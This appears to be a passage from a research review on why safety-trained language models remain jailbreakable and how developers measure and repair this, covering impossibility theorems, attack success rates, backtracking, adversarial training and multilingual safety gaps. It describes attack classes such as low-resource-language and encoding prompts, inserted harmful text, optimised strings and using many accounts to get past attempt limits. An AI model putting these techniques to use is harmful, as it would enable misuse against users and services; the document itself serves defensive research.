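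In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures from small tests. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that a response shows the harmful behaviour. They then find how high this probability is for the riskiest prompt in 100, in 1,000 and so on. Its negative logarithm falls roughly as a power of the number of prompts, so they can extend the trend to larger numbers. For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have a probability of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 1%. The negative logarithm has then fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the forecast for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 is about 13%.

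Jones and colleagues used 900 test prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Across all test sizes, the share was 72%, and 34% of forecasts were too low. They assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt, so their method predicts what happens when more people send the same kind of prompt. It doesn't predict what happens when someone searches for a better one.

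Attackers also reuse prompts that have worked. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studied a game in which players use prompts to break each other's defences. When an attack succeeded against a player, that player used the same text against someone else within seven days in 10% of cases, compared with 0.72% when the attack failed. After adjusting for factors such as the attack's wording and popularity, the difference was still 7.3 percentage points. One success therefore makes further successes more likely, which the formula for independent attempts does not account for.

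### Whether alignment can rule out jailbreaks

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that safety training can make harmful behaviour rare but leaves a prompt that brings it back. They write the model's distribution over text, M, as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

M = α · M₋ + (1 − α) · M₊.

Here α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has entered a prompt. Once the model has read a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the bad component against the good one:

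[α / (1 − α)] · [M₋(s) / M₊(s)].

Text that is much more probable under M₋ than under M₊ raises these odds. Suppose each sentence of such text adds at least β, on average, to the logarithm of the ratio. The odds then grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, and the model behaves more and more like M₋. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and prove that some prompt brings the expected score to within ε of the bad component's level or below. Its length in sentences is

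(1/β) · [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4].

The paper estimates that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 for the Llama models tested, and that β is between 5 and 20. If ln(1/α) is 18, the bad component has a weight of about one in 66 million. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, a prompt of five sentences is still enough. Making the component another million times rarer would add only about three sentences to the prompt. Constrained training can reduce α, but this barely lengthens the prompt an attacker needs.

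Some defences further increase the length of the prompt an attacker needs. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the input adds to this length in proportion to its own. In a conversation, the attacker has to write more to overcome the model's earlier refusals. Generating n responses and returning the best-behaved one adds only ln(n)/β sentences, or about 1.4 for 1,000 responses when β is 5.

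To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly, to stand in for M₋. Prompts built according to the theory made the ordinary chat model misbehave within about three sentences, and a safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, so it doesn't show that dangerous technical instructions are as easy to elicit. Wolf and colleagues also found that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the model before alignment. From this they conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

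The mixture itself is a weak assumption, since any distribution can be split in two. The stronger assumptions are that β stays above zero however long the prompt becomes, although a version of the theorem allows it to shrink slowly, and that M₋ keeps behaving badly after every possible prompt. Nobody can extract the true components from a deployed model to check either one. A service may also break the second assumption on purpose, by using a filter that replaces every response to a certain prompt with a fixed refusal. No component of the whole system then behaves badly on that prompt, so the theorem no longer covers the system. Limiting prompt length could help in theory, but few services could limit prompts to five sentences.

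The analysis by Su and colleagues takes a different route. They split each prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous procedure, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker keeps the concept and changes the query. A jailbreak succeeds if the total probability of harmful responses reaches a small threshold. Their theorem, titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", puts the chance that an attacker finds one at no less than

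1 − γ · (1 − Φ),

where Φ lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the attacker gains power or as harmful answers outnumber safe ones. The number γ measures how densely training packs models into the region that the attacker can't push across the threshold, compared with a uniform spread over all possible response distributions. If Φ is 0.99 and γ is 1, the attacker succeeds at least 99% of the time. With γ = 50, the bound drops to 50%, and from γ = 100 it allows any success rate, including zero. Safety training tries to make γ large, so jailbreaks are unavoidable only if that training has not worked too well.

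The theorem also assumes part of what it concludes, namely that the attacker can move the model's response distribution a distance ε towards harm. It further assumes that alignment leaves harmful answers possible while unrelated text stays rare. If a service samples from the model's full distribution, both harmful answers and every string of nonsense are possible. If it cuts off improbable tokens, as many services do, some harmful answers may become impossible too. Finally, the probability is for a model drawn at random from those that training might produce, whereas a service runs one particular model. The theorem gives a reason to expect jailbreaks but doesn't prove that a given system has one.

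Su and colleagues also point out that the drift penalty, which Safe RLHF uses too, discourages the model from dropping responses that the earlier model would give, including harmful ones. They changed the penalty so that, for harmful prompts, it compares the new model with the earlier model's response to the same prompt with a safety instruction added. Averaged over direct requests and ten kinds of attack, the attack success rate fell from 42% to 37% on HarmBench and from 28% to 21% on AdvBench. The most effective attack on AdvBench still succeeded 53% of the time.

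Later impossibility results depend on more idealised assumptions. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that no single setting of a model's parameters can exactly meet one requirement on a region of harmful inputs and a different one on a region of benign inputs. The proof treats the model as a real-analytic function, a very smooth function whose values in any small region determine its values everywhere. But such functions can come extremely close to two different targets in two separate regions, so the theorem rules out meeting both requirements perfectly, but not a tiny failure rate. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no guardrail, including a filter outside the model, is fully robust. Neither existence proof shows how many attempts an attacker would need.

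### Inputs that safety training missed

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an influential explanation of why jailbreaks work, based on two causes. The first is competing objectives, where an attacker sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the attacker uses a kind of input that the model understands from pretraining but that safety training never covered, such as an unusual text encoding or a less common language. In the terms used here, the support of P is smaller than the set of inputs the model can understand.

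Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the leading models in early 2023. Their attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts they evaluated, including all 32 in a set based on the developers' own red-teaming, which earlier safety training was meant to address. The developers therefore already knew the harmful topics, and only the form of the request was new. A developer who describes P by its list of topics would miss this kind of shift.

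Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger won't fix either problem. A more capable model understands more kinds of input, so more of them can fall outside its safety training unless that training expands too. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) formalises these two causes and adds a third, lack of robustness. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) describes "shallow safety", where refusal depends mainly on the first tokens. A model with this weakness can refuse a direct request but still continue harmful text that appears later.

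Other work suggests that attack success rates can overstate the harm. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success and didn't grade its accuracy, although the answers often looked informative to them. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured accuracy by making models refuse questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, and then attacking the models. On the hardest problems, one attack reduced a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by more than 80%, and two others by more than 40%. Jailbroken answers to dangerous technical questions may be wrong just as often. Accuracy matters less for some harms, such as harassment.

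### Constrained models under attack

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports a direct test of constrained models on adversarial prompts. Unlike Safe RLHF, the paper's method, CS-RLHF, trains its cost model on absolute safety labels, including labels on jailbreak responses. It also replaces Safe RLHF's changing multiplier with a fixed penalty on the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit. The constraint still applies to average cost and, as the paper states, not to each response. "Certifiable" refers to a proof that, with a large enough penalty, the best solution to the penalised problem exceeds the limit by at most a chosen amount, but this guarantee doesn't cover attack prompts.

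Safe RLHF and CS-RLHF each gave one response to each of 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with 20 prompts in each of ten categories, and people labelled the responses. Safe RLHF failed on 86 prompts (43%) and CS-RLHF on 17 (8.5%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 36% to 50% and 5% to 13%, so chance can't explain the difference. These are absolute failure rates, unlike the HarmBench win rates for RAD. The difference varied by category. On malware and hacking, Safe RLHF failed 12 times and CS-RLHF twice, while on economic harm both failed twice.

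The paper also trained models with only one of the two changes and scored all the responses with WildGuard, a separate safety classifier.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, by people | Safe and helpful, by people | Safe, by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Changing multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Changing multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
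| CS-RLHF | Fixed | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

All four models had a constraint on average cost, yet their failure rates on these prompts ranged from 8.5% to 43%. The rates depended heavily on what the cost model had learned and how training enforced the limit, neither of which can be inferred from the form of the constraint.

JailbreakBench was not a completely new test for CS-RLHF, because 200 prompts in the paper's own dataset follow a similar design. The paper's other attack tests are weaker evidence. On 120 new attack prompts from that dataset, Safe RLHF gave 98 unsafe responses and CS-RLHF gave 14, but the judge was the same cost model that CS-RLHF had been trained to satisfy. In a comparison on 40 attack prompts, 15% of CS-RLHF's responses were unsafe, and it gave about twice as many safe responses as OpenAI's GPT-5. CS-RLHF, the smaller model, may have done better because it had learned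 this collection's style of attack, and 40 prompts are too few to rank models by their general resistance to attacks.

These tests gave the attacker only one attempt at each prompt. If the same 17 prompts always break CS-RLHF and the rest never do, ten attempts at each prompt would still succeed on only 8.5% of them. If every prompt has an 8.5% chance of breaking it on each independent attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on about 59% of prompts. Sampling many responses to each prompt would show where the model lies between these extremes.

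### Training a model to take back harmful text

Sel and colleagues accept that a model will sometimes start to write something harmful, and train it to recover. The model learns to produce a marker that names the problem, followed by a command to delete a specific number of tokens. The software that delivers the response removes those tokens, and the model continues from there. Training starts with safe answers that have harmful passages inserted. Then, in a reinforcement learning stage, another language model checks each response. The reward is +1 for a safe response or a good correction, −1 for harm that the model doesn't correct, and −0.5 for deleting harmless text.

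The comparison model was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the same kind of reward, but without the backtracking parts. It had no cost constraint, so its results don't measure Safe RLHF. The table gives attack success rates, with ranges covering five models of one to nine billion parameters. Circuit Breakers is an earlier defence that interrupts a model when its internal state suggests harm.

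| Class of attack | Ordinary RL | Circuit Breakers | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 22–25% | 17–21% | 1–2% |
| Harmful text inserted partway through | 61–72% | 13–18% | 3–7% |
| Optimised text strings (AdvBench) | 62.6% | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| Optimised text strings (HEx-PHI) | 38.3% | 13.4% | 4.3% |
| Changed sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 51.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% |

Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning were highly vulnerable to inserted text, and backtracking reduced the attack's success rate to below 10%. That attack resembles the training data, which also contained harmful passages in the middle of safe answers. The results for optimised strings and sampling settings are better evidence of generalisation, because neither training stage included examples of those attacks. Scores on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics hardly changed.

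Sel and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack designed to suppress the backtracking markers as well. Its success rate stayed at 4.7% on AdvBench and 4.3% on HEx-PHI. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one way of adapting the attack. The defence also depends on the service deleting text before users see it, so it doesn't protect a model that the attacker runs directly.

### Adding attacks to the training prompts

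Developers can respond to a new attack by adding examples of it to the training set. This changes P. If A is the distribution of known attack prompts and the developer gives it a share ρ of the training prompts, the new distribution is

P′ = (1 − ρ) · P + ρ · A.

As with other failures added to the training set, low costs on the old prompts can offset high costs on the attacks. Even if attacks made up 10% of the new set, a model with an average cost of −5 on the old prompts could average +15 on the attacks and still meet a limit of −3. A separate limit on the attacks prevents this. At best, the model also meets that limit on new prompts from A, and the developer has to check this with a held-out test.

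After the developer retrains the model, an attacker who adapts searches for prompts on which the new model fails. Those prompts form a distribution A₂ that differs from A. The developer can add A₂ and train again, but each round covers only the attacks that someone has already found. Ideally, training would minimise h_max by finding the worst prompt in R at every step. In practice, the developer has to use a particular search method, and a different method may find a worse prompt. Wei and colleagues' new attacks worked on models that OpenAI and Anthropic had already updated against jailbreaks. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* warns that its own method may stop being safe as attack prompts evolve.

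Adversarial training can still increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need on average about two attempts against a model that fails 43% of the time and about twelve against one that fails 8.5% of the time. Twelve attempts take almost no effort if the attack is automated. The increase matters more if the service also limits attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the service closes an account after 20 suspicious prompts, an attacker with one account succeeds about 2% of the time. An attacker with 50 accounts gets 1,000 attempts and succeeds about 63% of the time.

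Training too hard against attacks can also make a model less useful. When *Certifiable Safe RLHF* raised its fixed penalty from 20 to 30, the cost model scored every response as safe, including those to attack prompts, but many responses became much less helpful.

A developer can get a valid statistical bound on the success rate of a specified attacker. To do so, they draw harmful requests at random, run a fixed attack procedure with a fixed number of attempts on each, and count the successes. The procedure may adapt to the model's responses, as long as the developer doesn't adjust the model to the test. If the attack fails on all 200 requests, the exact binomial method gives a 90% upper bound of 1.1% on its success rate for new requests of the same kind. The developer needs a new test if the attacker uses a better search method or makes more attempts.

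## Prompts in other languages

A model can receive prompts unlike its training prompts even when no one is attacking it. A person writing in Swahili may ask the same question as an English speaker, but in almost entirely different text. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes PKU-SafeRLHF, the Safe RLHF dataset, as a set of English preference pairs. If P contains only English prompts, a Swahili prompt lies outside its support, and the training constraint doesn't cover it.

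For the constraint to hold in another language, the model has to recognise what the user is asking for and respond as safely as it does in English, in text the user can understand. The cost model or judge also has to score that response correctly, or the developer won't notice a failure.

Searches found no multilingual tests of Safe RLHF, other constrained methods or cost models, so the evidence below comes from other kinds of safety training. Even for these, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), which introduces a dataset of refusals in 12 European languages, reports that few studies have systematically checked whether models behave consistently across languages.

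### Why safety training can carry over

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies selected from about 1,500 records. Two of the findings it reports suggest how safety training could transfer between languages. In models with safety training, refusals in different languages seem to follow a shared direction in the model's activations. Safety in different languages may also depend on a small set of shared neurons. If a harmful request produces much the same internal representation in every language, a model that learns to refuse it in English will tend to refuse it in other languages too.

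Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, tested this idea by intervening in the model. They used English prompts to identify "safety neurons", whose activity differs strongly between harmful and harmless prompts. Amplifying these neurons reduced harmful responses in several other languages, but by very different amounts. They then compared the safety neurons they found for each language. Languages with plenty of training data shared many of them, while languages with little data shared fewer, both with English and with one another.

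Lemofouet and colleagues report that several studies attribute the problem to pretraining, in which most models see far more English than Swahili or Bengali. A model trained on little text in a language may represent a request in that language too poorly to connect it with the refusals it learned in English. Tokenisers can add to the problem by breaking words in these languages into many small fragments.

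Zhao and colleagues translated 100 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF and compared the average log-probability per token that three models assigned to the safe and unsafe answers. For Llama 3.1, the difference was 1.58 in English, so a typical token of the safe answer was almost five times as probable as one of the unsafe answer. The difference was only 0.04 in Bengali and 0.05 in Swahili, which makes a typical token of the safe answer about 4 to 5% more probable. The attack success rate on the same prompts was 9% in English, 55% in Bengali and 57% in Swahili. The translations may explain some of the drop in the log-probability difference, since unnatural wording can make both answers improbable.

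Shin and Hwang (2026) measured transfer more directly in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*. They fine-tuned two models on 2,000 English safety examples and tested them on MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 harmful prompts with translations into other languages. In English, the share of unsafe responses fell from 10.2% to 0.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.9% to 1.9% for Qwen3 8B. The table shows the change in four other languages according to two automatic judges.

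| Language | Llama, Gemma 3 as judge | Llama, Qwen3Guard as judge | Qwen, Gemma 3 as judge | Qwen, Qwen3Guard as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 37.8% → 11.8% | 36.1% → 12.4% | 10.7% → 6.6% | 11.0% → 6.4% |
| Bengali | 42.8% → 20.0% | 36.6% → 16.6% | 32.0% → 31.5% | 17.0% → 14.4% |
| Swahili | 55.9% → 33.4% | 14.7% → 10.3% | 72.9% → 75.8% | 27.2% → 31.4% |
| Telugu | 47.4% → 31.5% | 42.8% → 24.9% | 50.0% → 51.2% | 33.5% → 34.3% |

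English training also reduced Llama's unsafe responses in other languages, but by less than in English. The reduction was 94% in English and, with Gemma 3 as the judge, 69% in Korean, 40% in Swahili and 34% in Telugu. Qwen's unsafe responses fell by 91% in English but did not fall in Swahili or Telugu. A developer who tested only in English would have concluded that the training worked for both models.

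A controlled experiment by Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, also suggests that English safety data mainly affects responses in English. They trained two copies of the same base model on 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy was then trained on 20,000 English safety examples and the other on 20,000 ordinary multilingual ones. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, a judge found the copy without safety training more helpful in 57.9% of English comparisons, but in only 41.6% on average in four other languages. That copy had seen more text in those languages, which should have given it an advantage. The experiment measured lost helpfulness, so it is only indirect evidence about how much safety transferred.

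### A lower average with a failing language

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report results for each language in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. They trained models on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested the models on MultiJail in those four languages and six others. GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or invalid (unnatural or irrelevant text). Qin and colleagues count both unsafe and invalid responses as successful attacks.

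The table gives attack success rates for two models. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate safe answers. ORPO trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Self-distillation is the version of Qin and colleagues' method in which the model trains on its own responses.

| Model and training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Javanese | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
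| Qwen-3-8B, original | 13.65% | 22.22% | 94.92% | 19.68% | 21.68% |
| Qwen-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 4.44% | 8.89% | 96.19% | 35.87% | 17.08% |
| Qwen-3-8B, self-distillation | 0.95% | 3.81% | 67.62% | 16.83% | 10.04% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 2.54% | 13.97% | 69.52% | 39.37% | 21.21% |
| Llama-3-8B, ORPO | 0.63% | 2.86% | 77.46% | 1.27% | 11.11% |
| Llama-3-8B, self-distillation | 0.63% | 2.22% | 4.13% | 5.08% | 2.03% |

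Supervised fine-tuning lowered Qwen's average attack success rate from 21.68% to 17.08%, although the rate rose in two of the ten languages. In the other eight, it fell from an average of 12.8% to 4.8%. The increase in Swahili was only four prompts out of 315, which could easily be chance. In Javanese, successful attacks rose from 62 to 113, far more than chance would explain. If the limit on the average were 20%, the original model would fail and the fine-tuned one would pass, despite the increase in Javanese.

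An average weighted by traffic can make a failing language even harder to notice. If 1% of prompts were in Swahili and the rest were spread evenly over the other nine languages, the fine-tuned model's average would be about 9%, with Swahili contributing less than one percentage point. The bound for small groups of users also applies to languages, so a low overall rate guarantees little for people who write in a rarely used one.

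The increase in the Javanese rate did not recur on a second set of prompts. On translated questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, the Javanese rate fell slightly, from 18.0% to 16.6%, while the Swahili rate stayed at about 97%.

The Swahili figures are also not harm rates. After self-distillation, 60.95% of Qwen's Swahili responses were invalid and 6.67% were unsafe. Qin and colleagues don't report this split for the original or the fine-tuned model, so we can't tell how many of those two models' Swahili responses were harmful.

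One example shows that a model can recognize a harmful request and still fail to answer it coherently. The prompt asked how much to charge men for sex with the user's 18-year-old daughter. In its written reasoning, the original Qwen model misread this as a question about paying for a wedding, and its answer repeated a meaningless Swahili phrase. After self-distillation, the model identified the request correctly in its reasoning and brought up its legality, but its Swahili answer was still incoherent. Better safety training can't fix incoherent answers if the model can barely write the language.

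Llama is a clearer example of harm increasing in one language while the average falls. ORPO roughly halved Llama's average rate, from 21.21% to 11.11%, but the rate in Swahili rose from 69.52% to 77.46%. Qin and colleagues say that only Qwen models in Swahili produced large numbers of invalid responses, and that unsafe responses dominate elsewhere.

### Repairs and the data they need

Self-distillation uses the same model as teacher and student. The student receives a harmful prompt in Bengali, for example. The teacher receives that prompt together with its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's, with more weight on tokens where the teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs. The method needs translated prompts but no example answers.

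For Llama-3-8B, this reduced the Swahili rate from 69.52% to 4.13%, although the training prompts included no Swahili. The model's average score on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed (48.17 before and 48.16 after), whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 17.65. The method can only transfer what the model already has, so it would work poorly for a model that responds unsafely in English.

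MPO, the method of Zhao and colleagues, trains the model to prefer safe answers in every language as strongly as it does in English. It needs a safe and an unsafe answer to each prompt in each target language, which Zhao and colleagues produced by machine-translating 100 English examples. On MultiJail, MPO lowered Llama 3.1's average attack success rate from 31.91% to 5.98% and its Swahili rate from 37.78% to 10.79%. DPO on the same data lowered the average to 14.65% but barely changed the Swahili rate, which was 37.14%. The improvement in Swahili therefore depended on the training method as well as the data.

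Shin and Hwang's layer-swapping method needs no safety data in the target language, but it does need 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in that language. They fine-tune one copy of a model on those instructions and another on English safety examples. To merge the copies, they compare how much each layer changed in each copy, relative to that copy's other layers. They use the layer from the copy where it changed more if the difference is clear, and otherwise average the two.

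Layer swapping is useful because ordinary language training can make a model less safe. With Gemma 3 as the judge, fine-tuning Llama on Korean instructions raised its unsafe rate in Korean from 37.8% to 57.9%, and swapping layers lowered it to 12.8%. In Swahili, the rate fell only from 58.5% to 48.8%. The copy trained on English safety data alone had a lower unsafe rate in Swahili, 33.4%, so developers who use layer swapping to improve a model's Swahili may have to give up some safety.

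Liang and colleagues edit the weights of the safety neurons directly, without further training. They need harmful and harmless prompts in the target language, which they get by translation, but no answers. Let X contain the model's internal features for harmful prompts in that language, and let S contain those for harmless prompts. Let D be the difference between the activations that English harmful prompts produce and those that X produces now. The edit Δ minimises

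‖XΔ − D‖² + γ‖SΔ‖² + λ‖Δ‖².

The first term makes harmful prompts activate the safety neurons as they would in English. The second keeps responses to harmless prompts the same, and the third keeps the edit small. Liang and colleagues also restrict Δ to a few independent directions so that it doesn't fit noise in a small set of prompts. They can then calculate the best edit in one step.

The edited models were tested on 313 translated harmful prompts per language. For Llama-3.2-1B, unsafe responses fell from 61 to 27 in Chinese and from 179 to 144 in Bengali, but rose from 109 to 115 in Hebrew. Unsafe responses in Hebrew also rose for the 3-billion-parameter version, from 39 to 46. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the edit helped these models in Hebrew. For Qwen2.5-7B, unsafe responses in Hebrew fell from 48 to 24 with the edit alone and to 11 when it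 was combined with MPO.

### Judges outside English

All these results depend on judges that may be unreliable in the languages where the models are weakest. In Shin and Hwang's tests, Gemma 3 marked 55.9% of the original Llama model's Swahili responses as unsafe, while Qwen3Guard marked only 14.7% of the same responses. Swahili ranked as the most dangerous of the four non-English languages under Gemma 3 and the safest under Qwen3Guard. In Korean, the two judges differed by less than two percentage points. They may disagree on Swahili because they treat garbled or irrelevant text differently, but Shin and Hwang did not test this.

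Qin and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 to judge 280,000 responses in ten languages. All three models gave the same verdict on 85% of the responses, but the average attack success rates could still differ several-fold between judges. For Llama-3-8B trained with rDPO, a variant of DPO, the rate was 6.4% when judged by GPT-4o, 3.7% by GLM-5.2 and 1.4% by GPT-5.5.

Human checks have so far covered only part of the problem. Five annotators agreed with GPT-4o on more than 97% of a sample of 1,956 responses, but they read English machine translations. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't validate the judgements in the original languages. A translation can make garbled text readable or remove a harmful detail. Yoon and colleagues used native speakers, one each for English, Korean and Chinese, and found similar agreement with their judge in all three languages. However, that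 judge compared responses for helpfulness, and the check included no language with little training data.

In constrained training, a weak cost model does more damage than a weak judge, because the language model is trained on the cost model's scores. Suppose an English cost model fails to detect harm in Swahili text and gives every Swahili response a cost of about −1. If the limit is zero, the average measured cost of Swahili responses always meets the constraint, so harmful Swahili answers never raise the multiplier. The developer would see the constraint met on Swahili prompts even though training had not made the responses any safer.

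One option is to translate each response into English before scoring it. Lemofouet and colleagues report that one study of toxicity detection found this worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. But Liang and colleagues warn that translation can lose the harmful intent, so the translator and scorer need to be tested together in each language.

### A separate limit for each language

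*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes constrained training with several safety functions, each with its own threshold. The same form can give every language its own limit. For language ℓ, the requirement is

E[c(x, y) | x is in language ℓ] ≤ −d_ℓ,

with a separate multiplier for each ℓ.

Training needs enough prompts in each language to estimate these averages. If a batch of 128 responses is split evenly among ten languages, each language gets about 13. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of a language's average cost is about 1.4 points, compared with 0.44 for the whole batch. A developer would have to use larger batches or average over more steps to keep the multipliers from reacting mostly to noise.

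The limits also need a helpfulness requirement in each language. Otherwise a model could meet its Swahili limit by refusing everything or writing nonsense, since neither is harmful. Yoon and colleagues found that safety training made Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models safer by fairly similar amounts across languages but reduced their helpfulness more outside English.

DeepSeek scores its models' safety separately for each language. Its test in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) has 9,330 questions and gives five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. Languages that score below 60 count as high-risk. If the scale runs to 100, a language can avoid that label with 25% unsafe responses if the rest are refusals, or 40% if the rest are safe answers. DeepSeek translated the full set of questions for widely used languages but only a sample for rarer ones, so the results are less precise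 for the rarer languages, where problems are most likely.

To test the finished model, a developer needs a separate sample for each language. To keep 90% confidence across ten languages, the developer again tests each at δ = 0.01. Showing that the harm rate is at most 1% then requires at least 459 responses per language, none of them harmful. The conversations that Yan and colleagues collected include 95 languages, which would require 683 responses each, or about 65,000 in total. MultiJail's 315 prompts are too few even for ten languages, because no harmful responses in any of the ten would still give an upper bound of about 1.5% for each.

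This correction is valid even if the tests use translations of the same prompts, which makes their results correlated. The developer needs it if the service opens in each language that passes, because every extra language adds another chance of a false pass. If the developer releases the model only when all languages pass, δ = 0.1 for each test is enough. A model that is unsafe in Swahili can then be released only if the Swahili test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 10% of the time. However, this stricter rule also makes a safe model less likely to be released. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests passes all ten only about 60% of the time.

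The test prompts should come from people who use the language. A bound from translated English prompts applies only to such prompts, which can miss local dangers. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which an OpenAI model, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people.

Each language also needs its own estimate of the judge's errors. With the same detection rate a and false-alarm rate f as in the earlier check of the cost model, a reported harm rate r corresponds to a true rate of

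(r − f) / (a − f).

Suppose the judge flags 5% of responses as unsafe in both English and Swahili, and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses in each. If it catches 90% of unsafe responses in English but only half in Swahili, the true rates of unsafe responses are about 3.4% and 6.3%. Estimating these catch rates requires examples of unsafe responses, which a safe model rarely produces. At a harm rate of 1%, native speakers would have to read about 10,000 responses to find 100 unsafe ones. Having them label the 459 test responses directly may be less work.

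Some prompts mix languages. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which such prompts got past GPT-3.5's safety training 67% of the time and GPT-4's 40% of the time. Many people mix languages in everyday conversation, especially in parts of Africa, so a developer would need to treat common mixtures as separate groups with their own limits and test prompts.
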